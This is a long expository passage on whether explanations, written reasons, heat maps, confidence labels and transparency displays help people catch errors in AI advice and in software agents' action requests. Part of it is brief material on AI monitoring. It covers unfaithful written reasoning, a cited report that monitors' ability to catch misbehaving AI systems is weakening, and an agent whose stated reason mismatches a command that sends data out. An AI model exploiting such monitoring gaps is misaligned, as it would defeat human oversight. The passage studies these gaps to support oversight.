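A language model writes a reason the way it writes any other text, one word or fragment at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Developers can have the model write its reasoning before its answer, a format called chain of thought. The reasoning is then part of the text the model bases its answer on, so it can influence the answer. If the model writes the answer first, it then writes a reason to go with that answer.

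Kayser and colleagues' system worked in the second way. One part picked a finding, such as pneumonia. Another part used that finding and the image to write a sentence in the style of the hospital radiology reports in its training data. When the finding was wrong, the system still wrote a reason for it in the same style.

A reader can check the factual claims in a written reason. If it mentions a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, a doctor can look there. If the area is clear, the doctor has grounds for doubt. If it is cloudy, the doctor still has to decide whether pneumonia is the best explanation, and cannot tell from the written reason whether the cloudiness influenced the model's answer.

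### Plausible, correct and faithful

Kayser and colleagues distinguish three easily confused properties of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, correct if its factual content is true, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

A model might diagnose pneumonia in every patient over 80 and give as its reason that the right lower lung looks cloudy. If the lung is cloudy, the reason is plausible and correct but not faithful. It may still help a doctor check this diagnosis, which is all that Fok and Weld's theory requires of an explanation. But the doctor couldn't tell from it that the model would have given the same diagnosis to an 85-year-old with clear lungs. The faithful reason, "the patient is over 80", would sound much worse but would better warn the doctor of this flaw.

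Faithfulness matters when the operator wants to know whether the system used a faulty reading, or whether to rely on the system for the next patient. SHAP scores are faithful in a limited sense, since they come from actual runs of the model, though some of those runs combine values that no real patient would have. Written reasons are not guaranteed to be faithful even in this sense. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system, typically by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

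### Heat maps and biased models

Wrong advice misleads specialists even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

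US guidance on clinical software had assumed that explanations could protect clinicians from such errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this for heat maps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

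Each clinician did two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

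| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have helped moderately, but they clearly did not recover the full loss.

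The maps did contain clues to the bias. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith mention that some maps highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice the colour over the bones, realise that the model was probably detecting age, and disregard its prediction. The clinician then still had to make the diagnosis without the model's help.

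Other experiments also found little benefit from adding an account of the model's reasoning to its prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw an AI system's advice with feature contributions, with similar past cases, or with only figures on the system's performance. Each group detected between 60 and 62 per cent of the infections.

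A newer comparison, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), found that physicians made the most false diagnoses when the explanation was a heat map. Across all types of explanation, they trusted half of the false AI diagnoses. The best format combined a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but even then 32 per cent of the physicians' diagnoses were false and 20 per cent partly false. The physicians saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the individual cases were.

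### Written reasons and wrong diagnoses

Kayser and colleagues compared written reasons with heat maps. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every condition, although participants believed they were using four different systems.

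Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people with written reasons were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Written reasons were most misleading when they contained mostly true statements about the X-ray. When the AI gave such a reason for a wrong finding, people were about ten points more likely to agree with it than if they had no explanation.

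Participants liked the written reasons best. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with written reasons, though both made the same number of errors. An organisation that chose its display by user preference would have picked the format that made errors hardest to catch. Decisions also took longer with a written reason, at 42.8 seconds compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation, which matters to an operator who has only a minute.

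*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with no time limit. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, a language model several generations behind today's best, as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step chain of thought. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the short answer.

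Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct its errors, but their figures give little support for this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with the step-by-step reasons, compared with 25.0 or 30.6 per cent with the short answer, depending on whether its few words of explanation were correct.

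Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a short answer. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often when the model gave its full reasoning. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong. That restriction leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered most, so neither analysis settles whether the format itself helped.

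The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists who saw it gave the model's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Adding reasoning may not make biased advice more helpful either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that biased output from language models sharply reduced how much they helped physicians, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore the benefit.

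A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an outside check on a model's recommendations instead of the model's reasons for them. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. Reviewers scored this group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects, but only the traffic light could change from case to case and so help physicians identify a bad recommendation.

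Overall, the clinical evidence is mixed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, counted 13 studies of whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Approving a treatment that a machine is about to give is different from diagnosing from an image. Researchers at Imperial College London studied such approvals for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed best dose for an individual patient.

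In their first experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for simulated cases on a computer. Recommendations from an AI system shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors without advice. When the system also listed its most important inputs, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the list. The experiment did not test whether doctors could detect errors, but the results show no sign that feature scores made them weigh the advice differently. Some doctors commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

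The group then moved to a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 physicians six cases each. The physicians examined the patient and chose their own doses before seeing the AI's recommendation. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. In two of the six cases the AI recommended a dangerous dose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky, infected heart valves and raised blood pressure.

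Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Including physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92 per cent. These results are far better than those with X-rays, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations were responsible, because no physician worked without them. Each physician saw four kinds at once: a comparison with other actions, a predicted change in the risk of death, the top five inputs, and influential past cases.

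Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Attention to the explanations did not rise significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice.

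They most likely succeeded because they already had a dose in mind, and an extreme recommendation stood out against it. They also weren't hurried, and spent more than five minutes on a case on average. An operator who sees the system's answer first, or has only seconds to decide, lacks at least one of these advantages.

The 29 per cent also matters because these physicians were about 2.9 times as likely to stop an unsafe recommendation as a safe one. Under the earlier example's assumptions, including its 5 per cent error rate, this ratio is below the required 3.8, so the overrides would do more harm than good. Real physicians would probably stop fewer recommendations if they knew that nearly all were safe, and delaying a reasonable dose may do little harm. Still, a display that helped them recognise safe advice would deserve as much attention as one that warned them of unsafe advice.

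### When an account of one decision helps

The case for explaining single decisions is stronger when the fault lies in an input that the operator can check. In the blood-pressure example, the scores direct a nurse to one reading out of three. With forty inputs and a minute to decide, the nurse might not check the right sensor without them. The scores help only if the nurse has a second way to take the reading.

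An explanation can also show that the model relied on something the operator knows is misleading. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. That may be a reasonable sign in the hospital that supplied the data, but a nurse who knows that the priest was visiting everyone on the ward that day can discount it. Such a discovery helps developers even more, because they can remove the input before anyone uses the model.

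Explanations may also break fixation, the tendency to hold on to a first idea and stop looking. A heat map over an overlooked part of the lung can prompt a doctor to look at the image again. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) found that physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited when the advice was correct. If the advice is wrong, the heat map draws the doctor's attention to the wrong place and may create a new fixation.

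Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits outweigh this risk when explanations are visibly worse for wrong answers than for right ones. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When good explanations accompanied right findings and poor ones accompanied wrong findings, a heat map and a written reason together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When this pattern was reversed, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Designers can test for the helpful pattern before deployment by having experts rate explanations of outputs known to be right or wrong.

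### Approving what a software agent does

The same distinctions apply to people who supervise software agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents pause before a risky action until a person approves it. The approval request may include the agent's reason, the exact command, its expected effects, or a combination.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent asks to delete a folder, explaining that it contains old build files that the project can regenerate. The agent does not know that a colleague has saved the only copy of this month's test results there. Its explanation is plausible and may even be faithful, since the agent did take the folder for old build files, but it is wrong, and the programmer cannot tell this from the explanation alone. A display that listed the folder's 4,812 files, marked the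 212 changed this week and showed that no backup existed would give the programmer a reason to stop and specific files to check.

The exact command has an advantage over any written reason because it lets the operator know precisely what they are approving, as long as the approval software shows the text that the computer will run and asks again if that text changes. However, reading commands takes skill, and some reveal little about what they will do. A line that starts a script does not show what the script contains, and a wildcard in a file name does not show how many files it will match.

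Operators therefore also need to see what the command would change. Separate software can often show this by doing a trial run that lists the affected files without touching them, or by displaying the old and new versions of a document side by side. The agent should not write this list itself, because its mistaken belief about the folder would then affect the evidence the programmer uses to check it. A trial run can't show all the consequences of an email or a payment, but the display can show the actual recipient, attachment or amount.

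The harder an action is to undo, the less doubt the operator should need to refuse it. Suppose that refusing a harmless command wastes two minutes. If a wrong deletion takes 20 minutes to reverse, then by the earlier rule the programmer should refuse when the chance of a mistake exceeds 2/(2 + 20), or about 9 per cent. If the deletion permanently destroys two working days' effort, or 960 minutes, the threshold falls to 2/962, about 0.2 per cent. A recent backup can therefore justify approving a command that the programmer should otherwise refuse.

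The agent's stated reason is still useful, because a list of effects cannot show whether the user wanted them. The operator can check the reason against the command. If the stated reason is to tidy up temporary files but the command sends data to an outside server, the mismatch strongly suggests that something is wrong.

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing the system's reasoning and verdict made people worse at catching its errors, but seeing quotations alone did not. A programmer who approves an agent's actions is in a partly similar position. A list of affected files resembles the quotations, and the agent's argument for its action resembles the reasoning and verdict. But the raters could spend minutes on each sentence, while a programmer may get dozens of requests an hour, nearly all harmless, and soon approve them by habit.

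*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) advises designers to give critical signals features that routine ones lack. On that principle, a request to delete something permanently should look different from a request to rename a file. Designers can also reduce the number of requests by letting the agent carry out low-stakes, reversible actions and record them for later review, which leaves the operator more time to consider irreversible ones.

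## Displays of goals, predictions and confidence

Feature scores and written reasons describe how a system reached one output. An operator who supervises a vehicle, a ship or a power plant also needs to know the system's goal and what will happen if nobody intervenes. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown lacked this kind of information.

### Three levels of agent transparency

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that pursues goals with some independence, and agent transparency means displaying its goals, reasons and predictions to the operator. The best-known model of agent transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and appears in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving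 its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The model describes what an agent has to display for an operator to keep track of the agent in the same way.

Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is its predicted outcome, the plan's likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

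Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator may not need all three of theirs. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because a good display should make an operator trust an unreliable agent less.

An operator with seconds to decide cannot read all this as text, so Chen and colleagues collected ways of drawing it. In one design for supervising several uncrewed vehicles, vehicles that could arrive sooner have larger icons, and vehicles that lack the right equipment have fainter ones. The operator can see at a glance why the system did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another design draws the fuel supply as a row of blocks and turns blocks red if a plan would use up the reserve. A wide margin around a predicted path can show that the prediction is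 uncertain.

### One advisory at three levels

Suppose an operator has to get an uncrewed vehicle to a search area as soon as possible, and a computer recommends a boat over a drone. Without delays, the drone would take 12 minutes and the boat 15. The operator's map shows a headwind that will delay the drone by 5 minutes and a current that will delay the boat by 4. The computer has not accounted for the current.

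| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | Goal: earliest arrival at the search area. Proposed action: send the boat. |
| 2. Reasons | A headwind delays the drone by 5 minutes. No delays on the boat's route. |
| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Predicted arrival: boat in 15 minutes, drone in 17. Sea conditions reported two hours ago. |

The boat will take 19 minutes, so the operator should send the drone. Level 1 would expose a different kind of mistake, such as the computer optimizing for fuel use. Level 2 exposes this mistake, because "no delays" contradicts the map. The predicted 15 minutes looks reasonable unless the operator redoes the sum, though the age of the sea report suggests where to look. At every level the operator needs something to compare the display with, and will send the boat if they read only the computer's side of the screen.

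### Choosing a vehicle in 25 seconds

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used a task much like this one in a series of experiments. A map shows two uncrewed vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle is scored on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot it. Lower scores are better, and percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Four symbols mark conditions such as rain. A symbol on a vehicle's route changes one of that vehicle's scores, and the participant can ignore symbols that are on neither route. A decision aid called the Recommender recommends one vehicle, labelled Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses the other, Plan B.

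When the Recommender is wrong, it has overlooked a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, so the participant can find every error by checking the map. On some other missions, it makes a smaller mistake but still recommends the better vehicle. Participants therefore can't reject advice just because its reasoning has a flaw.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time, and the training described the Recommender as only reasonably reliable. On 100 missions, a low-transparency display showed how the Recommender had weighted the three scores. On the other 100, a high-transparency display added bar graphs of each vehicle's calculated scores. Symbols above each bar showed the conditions the Recommender had taken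 into account and the amounts it had added or subtracted. If it had overlooked a condition, its symbol was missing.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

In 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, these rates mean that participants caught about 18 errors with either display. With the fuller display, needless overrides fell from about ten to seven, and the share of missions on which participants chose the better vehicle rose from roughly 82 to 86 per cent. In practice missions without any advice, they had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time, which is close to their score with the low-transparency display. With the fuller display, they did better than they had alone and better than the Recommender.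 Some of the gain over their unaided score may come from practice, since the unaided missions came first, but practice cannot explain the difference between the displays, because the researchers varied the order of the displays.

Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree. If they had stayed as ready to reject advice as before, the improvement would have let them catch about 77 per cent of the errors. The display may have contributed to the shift towards agreement, because it outlined the supposedly better score in green. When the Recommender had miscalculated, the outline could be around the wrong vehicle's bar, making the wrong choice more persuasive. Participants then had to notice a missing symbol or an incorrect number to resist it.

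### Labels that shift both rates

About half the participants also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent, and both figures were accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft hoped the lower label would prompt people to study the graphs when errors were more likely.

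Overall, the labels made no difference. People who had them accepted 89 per cent of the right advice and rejected 72 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 88 and 73 per cent for people without them. But the results for each label show that people who had them were paying attention to them.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
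| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s |

When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of both the bad and the good advice. They took longer, but their sensitivity did not improve significantly, even with the high-transparency display. Because the two confidence labels appeared equally often, the shifts roughly cancelled out. The missed errors are a concern for safety-critical systems, since people accepted over a third of the wrong advice when it carried the higher confidence label, compared with about a quarter under the lower one.

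*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simplified task of steering a ship away from collisions. In another experiment with the same task, the researchers told participants beforehand which features of the situation the decision aid used. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better. Such a briefing takes no time from the decision, and it can help an operator recognise facts the aid does not consider.

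### Agreement without better checking

Other experiments with the vehicle task found less benefit from the fuller display, or none. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can choose how much to see. In the first of two experiments, 73 participants received advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers set the transparency level, high transparency raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 92 per cent. It did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice, and sensitivity did not improve.

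When participants could choose, they asked for the fuller display on only 39 per cent of missions, although it took them no extra time. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when more was at stake. Twelve people never asked for it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate, and they reported a higher workload. In the second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues again found no gain in accuracy from either the fuller display or the choice.

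A fuller display can also replace a check the operator would otherwise have made. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those given more transparency used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved effort.

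That conclusion is fair if the display serves the same purpose as the calculator. But the calculator was a separate source, while the display came from the same system as the advice and could contain the same mistake. In the experiment, people checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

Reliable advice makes errors particularly easy to miss. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when the advice was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable, possibly because they no longer looked at the display closely enough. Most safety systems are far more reliable than the advice in these experiments.

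Telling people to be careful does not seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants who trusted the system more or less than its performance warranted received a message telling them to take their time and check the display. The message did not improve their accuracy, but a fuller display did.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that a fuller display improved accuracy only for participants with good attention control, the ability to concentrate on relevant information and ignore the rest. A display that works well on average could therefore still fail to help some operators, who may need a simpler layout or more practice.

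### Information without a recommendation

If a recommendation encourages people to agree, leaving it out might make them study the information more carefully. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions without a recommendation and 60 with one that was right 82.5 per cent of the time. One group saw no additional information, another saw only the calculated scores, and a third saw the scores with the adjustments behind them. After each mission, the last two groups had three seconds to say whether the additional information was accurate.

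Without a recommendation, people were better at judging the accuracy of the information, which suggests they had examined it more closely. But they chose the better vehicle less often and took longer. The additional information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation accompanied it.

This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which quotations without a verdict were the safer aid when the AI was wrong. The accuracy of the withheld recommendation may explain the difference. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's verdict was right only about 60 per cent of the time, so people lost little by not seeing it. In the vehicle task, participants lost a recommendation that was right on more than four missions in five. Designers could hide recommendations only where the system does poorly, if they can identify those cases in advance.

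### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews, rather than students, worked in a nuclear power plant simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual components, whose influence on the plant can be hard to see. Suppose a tank has a small leak, and an automatic controller keeps opening a valve to top it up. The water level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then starts to fall. A display of the controller's activity would let the crew notice the leak much earlier.

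Making component automation visible in this way improved the crews' performance. The third experiment used agent-oriented automation, which has a broader role and acts more like another crew member. The benefit did not clearly extend to this kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for the hidden influence of component automation, but developers should be cautious about assuming it will work for agents.

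A display of a valve's position adds one fact to what the crew already knows about the plant. When an agent carries out a whole procedure, the crew has to follow the agent's plan as well as the plant. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that introducing transparency into a whole work system can also change who does what and how the crew works together, with unexpected effects on performance.

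Designers are nevertheless extending the three levels to new kinds of agent. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends that an agent state its reasons or planned actions when the user is unfamiliar with the task. It also recommends matching the content to the stage of the work, with more about the agent's intentions during planning or when uncertainty is high. The nuclear results are a good reason to test such displays with their intended users.

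In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that transparency has generally improved performance in studies of experts in realistic settings, but they advise care with decisions that must be made quickly, such as those in ship navigation.

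### Why the reviews disagree

Summaries of this research reach different conclusions. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (2017), a review of five early experiments for the Australian defence department, found that giving an agent's reasons generally helped, but that adding further information sometimes made performance worse.

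In one of the five, by Mercado and colleagues, people chose between two plans for uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated agent. Showing them the agent's reasons raised the rate at which they correctly accepted its advice by 11 percentage points, to 87 per cent. Adding the agent's uncertainties raised it to 89 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with help from an agent. At the lowest level, the agent only recommended a change of route. The next level added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the highest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. Bhaskara lists this among the experiments in which additional information worsened performance, and Wright and colleagues thought the time had made the message ambiguous. A display should still show the age of its information, since an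 old report may be wrong, but an operator who doesn't know how quickly fog clears can't judge whether an hour matters. "Reported one hour ago, fog here usually lasts three hours" would be easier to use.

Two statistical analyses also appear to conflict. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's vehicle experiments and found that transparency makes decisions faster and more accurate, even though their two newest experiments had shown no gain in accuracy.

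The two analyses estimate different things. Pooling one group's experiments on one task gives a fairly precise estimate for that task. Rajabiyazdi estimated the average over all comparable studies, and if results differ greatly between studies, ten are too few to estimate that average precisely. Failing to show a benefit also doesn't show that there is none.

Studies of "transparency" also differ in what they add to the display. Some add reasons or predictions, others time stamps or uncertainties, and there is no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect. Studies also measure performance differently, which can change their conclusions. The 2024 vehicle study found a clear improvement in how often people accepted right advice, but none in how often they rejected wrong advice. Rejecting wrong advice matters most for an operator whose job is to stop wrong decisions, and the evidence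 that these displays help with it is weaker than the evidence for their other effects.

### Confidence in the cockpit and graded alarms

Confidence displays have helped in some settings. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots who used a decision aid to deal with ice forming on their aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw a graph of the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only how reliable it was overall.

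Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest why the pilots benefited when their own participants did not. The pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent of the time when it was low. With that aid, a person choosing between two options who accepted all high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would be right 89 per cent of the time when confidence was high and 75 per cent when it was low. With the Recommender, the same rule would give 90 and 40 per cent, because even its low-confidence advice was right more often than not.

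Some of the pilots reported using this rule. It worked well on the whole, but it led them to reject correct advice that had low confidence. A confidence label is therefore most useful where low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Otherwise it can only show the operator which advice to check, and the operator still needs a way to check it.

Graded alarms apply the same idea to monitoring. They add a middle stage, "potentially too high", between "ok" and "too high". In experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, people did better with graded alarms than with two-stage alarms.

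To see how a middle stage can help, suppose a two-stage alarm sounds 100 times and 30 of the alarms are real. If ignoring a real alarm is five times as bad as responding to a false one, the operator should respond whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds one in six. Each alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, so the operator should respond to all 100, including 70 false ones. If each false response counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 70.

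Suppose that a graded alarm reports "too high" 25 times, of which 20 are real, and "potentially too high" 75 times, of which 10 are real. An alarm in the second group has only a 13 per cent chance of being real. An operator who responds to the first group and ignores the second incurs a penalty of 5 for the five false alarms and 50 for the ten real alarms missed, or 55 in total. An operator who has time to check a second gauge for the doubtful group can reduce the total further.

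Graded information doesn't always help, though. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, using a decision aid that displayed a confidence level. Showing that level as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1 did not help people use the aid better. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that participants in the alarm experiments where grading helped also had a second task. With less time to verify each alarm, participants may have depended more on its grade.

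The form of the display may also matter. Chen and colleagues point out that the same change looks slight as a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 but fivefold as a rise in odds from 19:1 to 99:1. For an operator, the important difference is that errors fall from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities.

They also describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which colours showed the reliability of each piece of information behind the automation's advice, with green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less for people who had this display. If a weather report is marked red, for example, the operator can see that it needs checking, which a single confidence score would not show.

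### Whether the confidence is right

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that advice given with 90 per cent confidence is right nine times out of ten. Poor calibration can change whether the operator should override. If a missed error again does five times as much harm as a needless override, the operator should override when the chance of error exceeds about 17 per cent. A well-calibrated display of 90 per cent confidence means a 10 per cent chance of error, so the operator should let the decision stand. But if decisions shown with 90 per cent confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of error is 20 per cent and the operator should override.

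Designers need many cases to tell a well-calibrated system from an overconfident one. Out of 50 decisions with a stated confidence of 90 per cent, a well-calibrated system will usually get between 41 and 49 right. A system that is right only 80 per cent of the time could easily get 43 right and so look well calibrated. With 1,000 decisions, the expected totals are 900 and 800, so designers are very unlikely to mistake one system for the other.

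A system can be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose a system reports 90 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 decisions. It makes 900 of them in clear weather and gets 846 right, or 94 per cent. It makes the other 100 in fog and gets 54 right. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, which matches its reported confidence, but in fog it is wrong 46 per cent of the time. An operator who can see the fog should not rely on the displayed confidence.

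Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence display useful either. The Recommender could have reported 75 per cent confidence on every mission and been perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not have helped anyone find its errors. Software also usually can't adjust its confidence for a fact it doesn't have, so the computer that overlooked the current might still report high confidence about the boat.

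### Warnings about operating limits

In the fog example, a warning that the system is outside its operating limits would be more useful than its confidence score. Software can produce such a warning by checking measured conditions against a written list of requirements, such as a minimum visibility or a set of working sensors. An operator can easily understand the warning, but the list may omit a condition nobody foresaw. Software can also compare the current input with the data developers used to build the system and flag anything unusual. This may catch an unforeseen condition, but it will also flag harmless unusual inputs, and it may not identify what is wrong.

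Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, with the same costs as before. The system makes 100 decisions outside its limits, and 30 of them are wrong. The warning therefore appears with 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and about 7 per cent of the right ones, so it is about eight times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. The operator needs a ratio of only 3.8 to justify an override, as long as a better action is available.

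The warning loses this value if the designers set the limits too cautiously. If it appeared with 500 decisions, 35 of them wrong, it would flag 70 per cent of all wrong decisions and 49 per cent of all right ones. It would then be only about 1.4 times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. It would flag more errors than before, but an operator who acted on it every time would override 465 correct decisions.

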